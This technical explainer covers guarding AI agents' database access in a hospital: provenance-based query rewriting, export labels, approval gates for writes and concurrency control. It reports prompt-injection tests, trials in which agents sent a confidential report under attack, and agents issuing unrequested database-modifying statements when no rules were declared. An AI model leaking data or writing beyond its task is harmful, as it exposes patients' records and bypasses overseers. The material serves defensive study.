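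Researchers record provenance in two main ways. A logical method, as in the research system Perm, rewrites the query so that each output row also carries columns from the input rows behind it. An output row with many monomials must then appear once for each. A hospital-wide total based on a million invoices becomes a million rows instead of one, and the checker has to regroup them. A physical method, as in SmokedDuck, modifies the database engine so that it records the positions of the contributing rows while running the query. The checker then has to join those positions back to the tables to see what the rows contain. This method also needs an engine that can record provenance, and DAPLab says that almost none can.

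Passant stores no provenance. It adds the policy's summary to the query as one more column, and the database calculates it alongside the answer. Under the consent rule, the manager's query would become something like this:

```
SELECT code, unpaid
FROM (SELECT d.code, SUM(i.amount) AS unpaid,
             BOOL_AND(c.agreed) AS ok
      FROM Clinical.Diagnoses AS d
      JOIN Billing.Invoices AS i ON d.patient_id = i.patient_id
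      JOIN ConsentStatus AS c ON d.patient_id = c.patient_id
      WHERE i.status = 'unpaid'
      GROUP BY d.code) AS t
WHERE ok
```

The inner query is the manager's query with one more join and one more column. As the database adds up the amounts for F32, it also checks whether everyone in the group agreed. The outer query drops the groups that fail and removes the extra column, so a result that passes has the same form as the original query's result. Because Passant outputs ordinary SQL, it can sit in front of many different databases.

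Longer queries may join and group several times, so Passant has to carry the summary through each step. Its main method, Full-Push, goes down the query plan to find which summaries the policy needs and which tables supply them, then goes back up, carrying a partial summary with every row. For a count, each row of the source table starts with the value 1. A join multiplies the partial summaries of the rows it combines, and a grouping adds them up, as in the provenance notation.

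Full-Push works for counts, sums, maxima and other summaries that a database can assemble from parts. Partial-Push handles medians, which can't be assembled this way, by reading the source tables again and joining the policy's summary to the result near the end. A policy can also combine columns from two tables, for example by limiting the largest value of *T.x* + *S.y*. If the query groups one table before joining it to the other, Passant can't split that sum between them and must use the slower methods for part of the query.

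### What the check costs

The developers measured the cost with TPC-H, whose queries imitate the reports of a trading company. Their policy required at least one of the order lines behind each output row to have a quantity of 1 or more. It never removed a row. They chose it on purpose, because a policy that discarded rows would have left the database with less work and flattered the results. These are the slowdowns on DuckDB with roughly 10 GB of data:

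| Method | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Passant (Full-Push) | below 10% on every query tested except query 4 |
| Logical provenance | over 500% on query 4; between 2,000% and 75,000% where results had very many derivations, as in queries 7 and 9 |
| Physical provenance | 300% to 700% where a few output rows had many contributors, as in queries 1 and 6; could not run queries 4 and 18 |

At 75,000%, a one-second query takes more than twelve minutes. For comparison, DAPLab cites a query that went from 100 milliseconds to 100.11 milliseconds with Passant.

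Query 4 is slower because it uses EXISTS, which Passant rewrites as a join. A database can stop at the first match for an EXISTS condition, but the join has to find every match. This exception matters for the hospital because a query for the invoices of patients with a certain diagnosis has the same form and is one of the most important for the join rule to catch.

The developers repeated the test on a smaller dataset of about 1 GB with five engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. Ang and colleagues describe the average overhead as close to zero. On Umbra, the queries ran faster with the policy than without it.

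Neither test included a DIMENSION table. The policy used a column from a table the query was already reading, whereas the consent rule adds another table and join. Adding up to seven more source tables to a policy didn't change the relative overhead, but the query was already joining those tables. The consent rule would probably still be fast, since it adds one small table with a simple key, but nobody has published a measurement. The overhead is also more noticeable on very small operations. In the test with 1,000 updates, evaluating the policy took much of the time because each update was so simple.

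An organisation could let each person set a minimum group size for results that use their data, which might mean a million policies. Passant can merge these policies if they all come from a template such as "at least *K* different users", because meeting the strictest value of *K* satisfies all the others. TPC-H query 1 took about as long with a million of these policies as with one. However, if one person sets *K* to 5,000, that minimum applies to every result from the table, including results that don't use that person's data. The fairer rule, "if a result uses my data, mix it with *K* others", can't be merged this way, and Passant's developers warn that enforcing such rules in general easily becomes computationally intractable.

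Consent doesn't need a policy per person in the first place. The individual choices are values in ConsentStatus, and a single rule reads them.

### What the rewriting can't reach

Passant handles only monotonic queries, roughly those where new input rows can add to the result but can't remove rows from it. These queries can use joins, filters, unions and totals, but not a NOT IN condition like the one in the earlier query for patients without an F32 diagnosis.

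The obstacle is in the theory of provenance as well as the software. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) examined why the notation of sums and products has no fully satisfactory extension to queries that subtract one set of rows from another. A common workaround adds an operation called monus, which for ordinary numbers is subtraction that stops at zero. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) extends this approach to queries that keep or discard whole groups according to a total. One example is a query that lists diagnoses with less than 500 unpaid, where one more invoice can push a diagnosis off the list. The paper shows how to calculate provenance for these queries, but someone would still have to build a fast policy check on top of it. For now, a gate in front of the hospital's database should refuse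 any non-monotonic query that compares identifiers from Clinical and Billing. The gate can detect these queries from their text.

The rewriting can also fail on queries well within these limits, as it did on the counting queries in the FactGate experiments. These failures reduce usefulness but not safety, because a query that the database rejects discloses nothing. An agent's everyday SQL may still fail in this way, even though the overhead on TPC-H is near zero.

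The gate can usually determine whether a policy applies before a query starts, because it only has to compare the SOURCE tables with the tables in the query. (A union can be an exception. If one half joins Clinical with Billing and the other reads only Billing, Passant has to record which tables each row came from.) But the gate can't reach a verdict until it has the rows, so an agent may wait an hour for a query that is then cancelled. Some databases also send rows to the client as they find them, so KILL might come after the database has sent the first rows. The gate should hold back the whole result until the query has finished, and it should run writes in a transaction that it can still undo.

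Passant judges each query separately. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel costs and then for the same total without one employee. Both answers satisfy a minimum group size, but subtracting one from the other reveals that employee's expenses.

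## Blocking exports of sensitive tables

The hospital's export rule keeps Clinical data, and anything derived from them, out of the partner's bucket. To enforce it, the gate compares two labels. *L(d)* is the set of domains behind the data *d* that the agent wants to send. *K(s)* is the set of domains that the hospital allows the sink *s* to receive. The gate allows the export only if

*L(d)* ⊆ *K(s)*

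which means that the sink may receive every domain behind the data. Suppose the hospital allows Clinical and Billing data in the report bucket but only Billing data in the partner's bucket. A file labelled {Billing} can go to either place, but a file labelled {Clinical, Billing} can go only to the report bucket. The gate doesn't need to open the file. It can get *L(d)* for a query result from the static check, but somebody at the hospital has to decide *K(s)*, usually from the contract with the recipient.

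### Where data can leave

Saving a file in an outside company's bucket is plainly an export. Other sinks are easier to overlook:

| Sink | How data can leave |
| --- | --- |
| E-mail | In the text or an attachment, including copies to people in the cc and bcc fields |
| Web request | In the address itself: a request for a page ending in `?code=F32` gives the code to the site's owner |
| Log | In the queries and results that the agent's software records, perhaps with an outside monitoring company |
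| Shared folder | To everyone who can open the folder, now or later |
| Code repository | In a data file that the agent uploads along with its code |
| Prompt to an outside model | In every row that the agent's software passes to the model |
| Answer to the user | In the text, if the user may not see all the data behind it |

The prompt is the first route by which data can be exported. If an outside company hosts the agent's model and the hospital hasn't cleared that company for Clinical data, the gate has to block the agent's request to read a diagnosis. The hospital can clear the company under a contract, run the model itself, or have the agent write queries without seeing the results.

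*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools and checks a similarly long list, including model prompts, messages to people, calls to tool servers, Git, file writes, shell commands and some of what appears on screen. Each operation must be labelled as bringing data in, sending data out, both or neither, because a command's name doesn't always make this clear. *SafeFlow* (2026) treats sending data outside as irreversible, so it holds every such transmission until explicit release conditions are met.

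### Listing the permitted sinks

A blocklist specifies the sinks that may not receive certain data and leaves all others open. If the hospital blocks the partner's bucket and the partner opens a second one, the agent can send diagnoses there until somebody adds it to the list. With an allowlist, the gate refuses the second bucket from the start because only listed sinks may receive the data, but legitimate new recipients have to wait for an administrator. Agent libOS's default falls between the two. It treats a sink that matches no entry as untrusted and lets it receive data of normal sensitivity but nothing above that.

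An allowlist entry also has to be narrow. If the hospital permits a file-sharing website by its domain name, it permits every account on that website, including any that an attacker opens. The entry should name the account or folder.

*Environment Steering*, by Summers and colleagues, creates an allowlist for each task and represents every tool's inputs and outputs as database tables. When the agent tries to send an e-mail, the system treats the call as a new row for the table of e-mail inputs and applies data flow control to it before the tool runs. A policy can require the recipient to match the address in the user's request. If the request names no recipient, the policy compares the recipient with a placeholder that matches no real address, which blocks all e-mail. If the agent has to find the address in a document, such as a bill, the policy requires the address to appear in a document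 the agent has read, and a language model also checks whether an attacker planted it there.

A language model writes these policies and is instructed to check a message's destination rather than search its contents for secrets. Such a search would block a legitimate message that happened to contain the protected value, and it could miss a secret the agent had reworded.

When a policy blocks a call, the agent receives the failed condition, an explanation and the names of the tables that should supply a valid value. Summers and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which attackers interrupt shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks with planted instructions. With the open model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Each of the nine other defences in the comparison stopped most attacks or let the agent complete many tasks, but none did both.

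Much of the gain came from the explanations. When the system ended each run at the first violation, task completion was 36.2 percentage points lower than with no defence. With a generic warning it was 10.5 points lower, and with the specific explanation it was 6.5 points higher. On AgentLeak, which measures disclosures such as returning the wrong patient's record, the policies reduced the attack success rate by an average of 66.9 points across five models.

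The policy-writing instructions leave some sinks open. They omit the cc and bcc fields because the system can't yet apply conditions to those lists, so an agent could e-mail a permitted recipient and copy in someone who shouldn't see the data. They also omit web addresses when the task names no website, and rely on a separate check for those.

An allowlist drawn from the user's request could also let diagnoses reach the hospital's partner. If a manager legitimately asked the agent to send the partner a file, the partner's bucket would be on the list, and the check would pass whether the file held invoices or diagnoses. The hospital's rule depends on which data goes to which sink, so the gate also needs labels that stay with the data as the agent works on it.

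### Labels that combine

Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper "A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow" sets out the general method. It needs a set of labels, an order that determines which flows are permitted, and a rule for labelling data that come from several sources. When each label is a set of domains, the order is set inclusion and combined data get the union of their sources' labels. Clinical and Billing give four labels: the empty set, {Clinical}, {Billing} and {Clinical, Billing}. Data labelled {Clinical} can't flow to a sink cleared only for {Billing}, and data labelled {Billing} can't flow to a sink cleared only for {Clinical}. A single scale of secrecy couldn't block both flows, because one label would have to rank at least as high as the other and could then receive its data.

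In a lattice, any two labels have a lowest label that covers both, called their join. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use labels with three parts: a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C*, and a mark *t* that is true if the source is trusted. The join is

(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

As in SPA, the result takes the stricter secrecy and the lower trust. It also keeps all the categories.

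Suppose the hospital's agent is using trusted sources to prepare a letter for the partner. The partner's bucket may receive only Billing data at the level Internal or lower.

| Step | Sensitivity | Domains | May the result go to the partner? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the public price list | Public | none | yes |
| 2. Read the total of unpaid invoices | Internal | Billing | yes |
| 3. Write a paragraph from both | Internal | Billing | yes |
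| 4. Read the number of F32 diagnoses | Confidential | Clinical | no |
| 5. Add that number to the paragraph | Confidential | Billing, Clinical | no |

Labels can list permitted readers instead of domains, as in Microsoft's example of the sales figures in Alex's inbox. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses such labels in a policy that lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. CaMeL, an agent system that Girrens and Wang discuss, tags each value with its origin and permitted recipients.

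The table applies only if the software can track which inputs went into each text. A program that inserts two numbers into a template can do this, but a language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can be sure which parts influenced a sentence. After step 4, the model could include the number of diagnoses in a letter meant to contain only prices. Agent libOS therefore never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used the data. If the manager now asks the agent to send the partner the price list, and the agent retypes it, the gate blocks the export.

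One remedy is to keep the sensitive content out of the planning model's context, as SPA does with its quarantined model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes this dual-LLM pattern, in which the planning model handles only a reference to the result. The agent could then attach the original price list with its own Public label, unaffected by the diagnoses.

### Totals, summaries and masked copies

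If labels can only rise, more and more data end up with the most restrictive one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Once every piece of data has every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything. Even the yearly number of admissions would keep its Clinical label, so the hospital couldn't publish it without a controlled way to lower labels, which security researchers call declassification.

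The label on derived data should depend on how the data was derived. A total over 4,000 patients reveals little about any one of them, but the manager's earlier total of 250 described a single person. The hospital could lower the label on a total that meets its minimum group size. A language model's summary can repeat any detail from its source, so it should keep the source's label until somebody has checked it. A masked copy, which replaces patient numbers with random codes, still has one row for each diagnosis, and any visit times in it could identify many patients. It should also keep the source's label unless the data's owner has reviewed that masking method.

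The agent shouldn't make these decisions, just as it shouldn't assign labels. The remaining options are a person, a fixed program that the data's owner has approved, or a separate language model.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether the destination is authorised. When the content also needs checking, a separate, isolated model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and it releases the message only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This would solve the problem of the price list, but it would block a hospital-wide total of diagnoses, which is obviously related to the records behind it.

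*GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled part of a model's input influenced its output, then asks a language model to allow or deny the flow. Strong influence doesn't prove that a flow is harmful, because a user's request may require private information. But the hospital's rule forbids sending the partner the list of patients with depression, even if the partner needs it to run its payment-support scheme. The hospital could safely let a model block exports that the labels allow, since a mistake would only delay some work. If it let the model lower labels, the export rule would be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

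### Approving the content and the recipient together

Agenra uses a fixed program to lower labels. In its main example, an agent may send Alice the public fields of a private report, but only once. A function called Sanitize selects the approved fields and labels its output Public. The original report stays Confidential, so the mail tool, which accepts only Public data, cannot send it.

A Public label alone would still let the agent send the fields to the wrong person, or send Alice something else. Agenra therefore makes three more checks:

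1. The message must be the stored output of Sanitize. The same words from another source don't qualify.
2. The recipient must match the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
3. The agent must not have used its one attempt. A failed attempt counts.

The agent refers to stored values by handles, names that it can't redirect to other values, so it can't submit the summary for checking and then send the raw report instead. A person can also be asked to approve the exact message. That approval doesn't change any labels, so it can't release the raw report by mistake.

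Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no message that passes these checks depends on a Confidential source except through a trusted release function such as Sanitize. This holds because every ordinary step gives its output a label at least as sensitive as its inputs, so a Confidential source would make the message Confidential, and the mail tool would reject it. The proof assumes that the sources have correct labels and that the system records every dependency. It also assumes that Sanitize works correctly. If the function leaves a secret in one of the approved fields, Agenra will send it.

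In 20 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen sent the raw report 15 times and Hermes once. Neither model sent it with Agenra or with a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand for this task. With or without a guard, Qwen completed the task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs and Hermes in 10, although both completed all five runs without an attack. In separate GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those runs couldn't show any benefit from using one.

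The trials used an earlier policy that lacked the first check. When the researchers replayed the agents' calls, this policy let through five messages whose text hadn't come from Sanitize. Each message had an acceptable label, so the gap was in the policy rather than in the lattice. Adding the check blocked all five and still allowed all six legitimate ways of doing the task.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

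An export ban usually needs exceptions, for example when a court orders a hospital to hand over records. The gate then has one rule that forbids the export and another that permits it, so it needs a way to determine which rule takes precedence.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which resolves conflicts between rules with explicit priorities. (Deontic logic is the logic of permissions, prohibitions and duties.) In one example, an organisation forbids the export of any regulated dataset. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential (a signed digital statement) from a compliance authority named in the policy. A third rule gives the permission priority over the ban. AgenticRei refuses the export if the agent has no credential or has one from another issuer. It also refuses any request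 that matches no rule or causes an error in the policy engine.

Joshi and colleagues contrast this with two widely used policy engines. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission, and in Open Policy Agent the outcome depends on the order in which the policies load. An administrator could get the same verdict in Cedar by writing the exception into the ban. But a separate priority rule lets an auditor see which authority may override which ban, and lets a higher authority control changes to that rule.

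AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a whole class of data. If the hospital's register of data types defines a treatment plan as a kind of health record, a ban on health records covers treatment plans without anyone editing the ban. Someone must still classify each new table correctly.

In early measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype only simulates the credential check, though. It compares the issuer's name with the policy but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would pass. The example credential is also very broad, because the rule doesn't limit it to a particular dataset or destination. A hospital that copied the rule would let an agent with a waiver for one table export every regulated table to anyone.

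*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for controlling agents' actions that shows how to narrow an exception. When an agent asks to export database logs, the system turns the request into a contract that lists the source tables, the destinations and what to redact. It adds the table descriptions and checks whether the records are under a legal hold. If policy bans agents from exporting that kind of data, the system refuses. Otherwise, it sends a redacted version for compliance checks and several people's signatures. The resulting certificate covers only that contract. This case is an illustration, and the prototype only simulated the systems it acted on. The hospital could use the same kind of contract to let an agent export one table of diagnosis totals to the partner's bucket, with small groups removed.

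Conflicts can also arise when an administrator loosens a rule. Suppose the agent has two single-use permissions, one to send a report to a regulator and one to send a report to the partner. The administrator widens the regulator permission to cover either recipient. If the agent now sends a report to the partner first, it uses up the wider permission and can't send one to the regulator, but it can send a second one to the partner. Agenra tests for this problem by checking whether a new policy still allows every sequence of actions that the old one allowed. Out of 51 policy changes, it certified all 21 that preserved the permitted work and none of the 30 that didn't. The test doesn't show that a change is safe. For example, adding a second permission to send a report to the partner would pass, because the agent could still do everything the old policy allowed.

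### US limits on exporting personal data

The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) sets an export rule based on both labels and quantities. The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed it in July 2026.

The rule applies to a transaction only if all three of these conditions hold:

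- **Recipient:** it gives access to a "country of concern" or a "covered person", which includes companies based in such a country and companies that it owns by half or more. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.
- **Type of deal:** it involves data brokerage (selling or licensing data, for example) or a vendor, employment or investment agreement.
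- **Data:** it involves government-related data in any amount, or sensitive personal data above a threshold for their category.

| Category | Threshold: data on more than |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location data | 1,000 US devices |
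| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Covered personal identifiers, such as names linked to Social Security numbers | 100,000 US persons |

If a dataset combines several categories, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The rule prohibits data brokerage that meets the conditions. The other three types of agreement are generally allowed if they meet federal security requirements. The rule also has exemptions, including some for clinical research.

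The thresholds apply to the total across all transactions between the same two parties in the preceding 12 months. If an agent gave a covered vendor the diagnoses of 6,000 patients in March and of 5,000 others in October, the second transfer would take the total over 10,000. A gate would need to keep a running count of people for each recipient and data category. Masking the data wouldn't reduce the count, because anonymised and encrypted data are still included.

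Government-related data have no threshold. They include precise location data from within listed areas, which number 736 according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They also include sensitive personal data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent federal employees. To show what location data can reveal, the Department of Justice cites journalists who used purchased advertising data to track devices inside a German air base where the US reportedly stores nuclear weapons. They tracked up to 189 devices, far below the general threshold of 1,000.

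Labelling the recipient can require researching who owns it. In one of the rule's examples, a person living in China owns half of company A, which wholly owns companies B and C. B owns 20% of company D and C owns 30%. Together these stakes make D a covered person, although neither would alone. A gate can't determine this from the address of D's bucket, so somebody has to trace the ownership and record the result in the sink's label.

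A dataset's label can depend on how the sender describes it. A list of home addresses alone doesn't count as covered personal identifiers. According to the rule's examples, it does count if the seller describes it as the addresses of active-duty military officers in a certain county, but not if the seller describes it as the addresses of households that watched most of a television series. Both lists could come from the same table in the same format, so a gate that labelled only the table would miss the difference. The gate also needs to check the file's name, headings and accompanying message.

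## Holding writes until they are approved

To enforce the hospital's write rule, the gate has to detect every operation that would change Billing.Invoices, hold it until someone approves or rejects it, and run exactly the operation they approved.

### What counts as a write

| Kind of write | Example | What the gate needs to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to rows | INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | The parsed statement, including its inner parts |
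| Change to structure | CREATE, ALTER, DROP | The parsed statement |
| Temporary table | CREATE TEMP TABLE | The parsed statement and the place where the database keeps the table |
| Function with side effects | `SELECT waive_debt(102)` | A list of functions that somebody has reviewed |
| Tool call that changes another system | A request to a bank to refund a patient | A declaration of what each tool changes |

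Neither searching for keywords nor checking a statement's first word reliably identifies writes. A filter that searched for the word DELETE would block a harmless search for letters containing that word. It would also miss `SELECT waive_debt(102)` if waive_debt is a stored function that updates the patient's invoice. In PostgreSQL, a statement that starts with WITH can delete rows in its first part and end as an ordinary SELECT. `SELECT ... INTO` creates a table, and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs a statement to report how long it takes.

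A parser can find the write in all these cases except the function, whose body isn't in the text. The gate also needs the schema, because one change can cause others. If the database is set to delete a patient's invoices along with the patient, a statement that deletes a patient also changes Billing.Invoices without mentioning that table. A trigger, a program the database runs automatically after a change, can do the same.

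Parser-based checks can also block legitimate queries. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested agents that answer questions about payments data. In one set of runs, a check meant to reject `SELECT *` also rejected the harmless `COUNT(*)`. Ye replayed the 160 distinct queries the check had rejected and found that 79 were legitimate. The error message cited a `SELECT *` that these queries didn't contain, so the agents tried unrelated changes until one passed.

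As a backstop, the gate can run any statement it classifies as a read in a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL then blocks changes to ordinary tables, even from inside a function, but it can't stop a function from contacting an outside service.

Temporary tables disappear when the database session ends, so they don't change the hospital's records. The gate can usually allow them if they inherit the labels of the data they hold. Tool calls may contain no SQL, so the gate depends on each tool's declarations. Under deny by default, it holds any call to a tool without declarations.

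### From proposal to execution

Suppose the agent wants to waive the debt of patient 102, who has one unpaid invoice for 250. A complete approval takes six steps:

1. The agent sends its UPDATE statement to the gate. The agent's own account can't change the table.
2. The gate freezes the proposal. It stores the exact statement, the values that go into it and the name of the database. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any of these change.
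3. The gate works out the effect, for example by running the statement in a transaction and then undoing it. Here, one invoice for 250 would go from "unpaid" to "waived". The gate also notes the invoice's current version.
4. A person reads the gate's description of the effect and approves or rejects the change. For routine changes, a fixed rule can decide instead.
5. The gate records the approval with the hash, the predicted effect, the invoice's version, the approver's name and an expiry time.
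6. The gate checks that everything still matches, runs the statement and marks the approval as used.

The final step could look like this:

```
execute(proposal, approval_id):
    begin transaction
        lock and read the approval record
        if it is missing, expired or used:         undo, REFUSE
        if hash(proposal) differs from its hash:   undo, REFUSE
        lock the affected rows
        if their versions have changed:            undo, HOLD
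        run the statement
        if the effect differs from the prediction: undo, HOLD
        mark the approval as used
    commit
```

The lock on the approval record stops two copies of the agent from using the same approval at once. The gate compares the effect after running the statement because locking the existing invoices doesn't stop new ones from arriving. HOLD means the gate requests a new decision.

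Each safeguard prevents a different failure:

| Missing safeguard | What could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Hash of the statement | A manager approves the waiver for patient 102. The agent then changes the filter to `status = 'unpaid'` and waives every open debt. |
| Recheck of the data | A second invoice for 900 arrives before the statement runs, so the hospital waives 1,150 instead of 250. |
| Single use | The agent has approval to take 50 off a bill. It gets no reply, tries again and takes off 100. |
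| Expiry | An approval from March takes effect in June, after the patient has agreed to pay in instalments. |
| Approval records that the agent can't write | The agent reports that finance has approved the waiver, perhaps because an e-mail said so, and the gate accepts the claim. |

Each confirmation in NOMOS, another system for checking agents' actions, also works only once. An approval doesn't replace rules about a write's content, such as PGN policies that test each inserted row.

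A database transaction can't cover an action in another system. If the gate sends a bank a refund request and crashes before recording the response, it has no record of whether the bank paid. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test of this situation. A simple recovery program sent the request again and reported success. A more careful one sent only one request, recorded the outcome as unresolved and stopped so that somebody could check. If the bank accepts an identifier with each request and ignores repeats, the gate can safely try again.

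### Who may approve

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every part of a transaction. David Clark and David Wilson made it a basis of computer security in their 1987 paper "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies". They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and errors in their records.

In one of Clark and Wilson's examples, a company buys something in four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising the payment. If a different person takes each step, a false payment requires several people to conspire. Under their model, staff can also change important data only through certified programs, and a list specifies which user may run which program on which data. A person who can certify a program may not run it.

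In the hospital, the agent's account could run the program that proposes a waiver but not the one that approves it. The agent must also be unable to change the approval records or the list of approvers.

The hospital still has to decide who should approve. If the manager who gave the agent its task also approves the waiver, the approval confirms that the agent understood the request, but nobody independent has checked the manager. For large waivers, the hospital could require approval from somebody in finance. A second AI model is a weaker substitute. Jarmak recommends a separate reviewer that starts from the evidence instead of the author's explanation, but warns that it may share the first model's training biases or rely on the same misleading documents.

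### Holding the statement as a draft

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that turns most writes into drafts. An agent can first request a preflight, in which the gateway summarises the effect of the write and returns a hash. For a tool *t*, its input *x* and the predicted impact *I(t, x)*, the hash is

*h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I(t, x)*))

*C* puts the information into a standard format, so that the same content always gives the same hash, and *H* is the hash function. The agent then submits the action, and the gateway stores it as a draft for a person to approve or reject. The agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk write.

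The preflight hash can stay the same even when the data changes. Suppose the impact summary includes only the number of invoices that will change, which is one. If patient 102 pays the bill before the approval arrives, the UPDATE still changes one invoice, now from "paid" to "waived", and the hash stays the same. OpenPort therefore offers an optional check called a state witness, a second hash computed from the current state of the affected records, such as their version numbers. If this second hash has changed by the time of execution, the gateway refuses the write, and the agent should request a new preflight and approval.

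Administrators can let some tools execute without a person's approval, but only for a limited time. During that time, high-risk actions also need a written justification and, depending on the configuration, a matching preflight hash and an identifier that prevents repeats. An authorised request that doesn't meet the conditions for automatic execution becomes a draft. A request that the agent has no permission to make doesn't create a draft, which keeps the review queue shorter.

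OpenPort's preflight references should expire, but drafts can last a long time, so the hospital would have to set an expiry for drafts. The first release passed 20 unit tests, including tests of drafts and approvals, but had no tests yet of the state witness or repeated requests. These two safeguards from the table above are in the specification, but there is no evidence that the software applies them correctly.

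### Writing to a branch

Drafts work well for a single UPDATE. They are harder to review when an agent runs a pipeline, a series of programs that rebuilds several tables, because a reviewer would have to work out the result from the code. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, describe Bauplan, a system that lets the agent make all its changes on a separate branch of the data. (A lakehouse is a data platform that keeps its tables as files in cloud storage.)

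A branch works like a private copy, but it shares unchanged data with the main version, so Bauplan can create one quickly even for billions of rows. When the agent finishes, a merge publishes all its changes to the main version at once. Without this single merge, a pipeline that failed after updating its first table would leave the new version of that table beside an old version of the next, and other users could join the two.

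In Tagliabue and colleagues' main example, an agent repairs a broken pipeline. An engineer writes a verifier, a program that tests whether the result meets certain conditions. The agent works on a branch until it has a solution, then the platform runs the verifier, and the engineer reviews the result before merging it. Bauplan's ordinary run command merges automatically when the pipeline succeeds, without this review. The hospital would need to reserve merges into Billing.Invoices for an approver.

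A branch lets the reviewer look at the actual new rows instead of a prediction. It also lets the agent make and correct mistakes without approval for each attempt. But a branch, like a transaction, can't recall a message the agent's program has already sent. Bauplan reduces this risk by running the agent's functions without internet access. The main version may also change while the reviewer is deciding, so a recheck is still needed before the merge. Tagliabue and colleagues argue for the design and provide a working example, but they don't measure how often it prevents damage or how much it slows the work.

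### Several agents at once

Rechecking the affected rows isn't enough if an approval depends on something that other agents can use up. Suppose the hospital allows up to 1,000 in waivers a month and has already waived 700. Two agents each propose to waive 250, for different patients. Either waiver alone would bring the total to 950, so a rule approves both, and the hospital ends up waiving 1,200. Neither invoice changed while its waiver was waiting, so checking the invoices' versions finds nothing wrong.

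*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) calls this stale authorization and presents MasuGate, a system that prevents it. Each rule and operation must declare which shared facts it depends on or changes, such as the monthly total. MasuGate locks those facts while it checks the rule and carries out the change. The result must be the same as if the operations had run one at a time, each checked immediately before it took effect. The second waiver would therefore be checked against a total of 950 and fail.

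In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. A simple check without coordination allowed 79.4 on average. The policy engine Cedar, which received the current total as an input, allowed 80.8. MasuGate allowed exactly 50 and let unrelated work continue. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second, compared with 52.7 for a system that locked everything.

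Human approval makes the problem harder because the wait is longer. Another test made 10% of transfers wait one second for approval while other transfers tried to use the same budgets:

| Method | Approvals that became invalid | Unrelated work completed during the wait, 2 to 8 teams | The same, 64 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock everything until the decision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck after the decision | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
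| Hold the affected budget | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

A recheck prevents overspending, but it can waste the reviewer's time, because another transfer may use up the money first. That happened to every approval here because of how the test was set up, and a real organisation would probably lose fewer. A hold makes other transfers wait for the decision, whereas with a reservation MasuGate sets aside the amount and can immediately refuse another transfer if the remaining budget is too small. A reservation makes more sense than a hold for the hospital's monthly limit, since a small waiver can go ahead while a larger one awaits approval.

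Peng also simulated 256 purchases with shared budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent, another system for governing agents, completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. The tests used scripts instead of language models, so they show how the systems handle competing requests but not how often real agents would make them. MasuGate's guarantee also fails if an employee or another program changes the budget without going through MasuGate, and Peng leaves actions in outside systems for future work.

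### Telling the agent not to write

An organisation could also simply tell the agent which operations are forbidden. Ye's experiment offers some evidence of how well this works. Four models answered 401 questions about a payments database under four conditions, which produced 6,416 transcripts. In two conditions, the agents had ordinary database tools and no declared rules. In the other two, the prompt listed the permitted tables and forbidden operations, and a program checked every query against the same list.

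None of the questions required a change to the database. Without declared rules, the agents still submitted 166 statements that would have changed it, across 26 tasks. With the rules, they submitted none:

| Model | No rules, table structure only | No rules, full manual in the prompt | With rules, both conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 27 | 92 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 24 | 1 | 0 |
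| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

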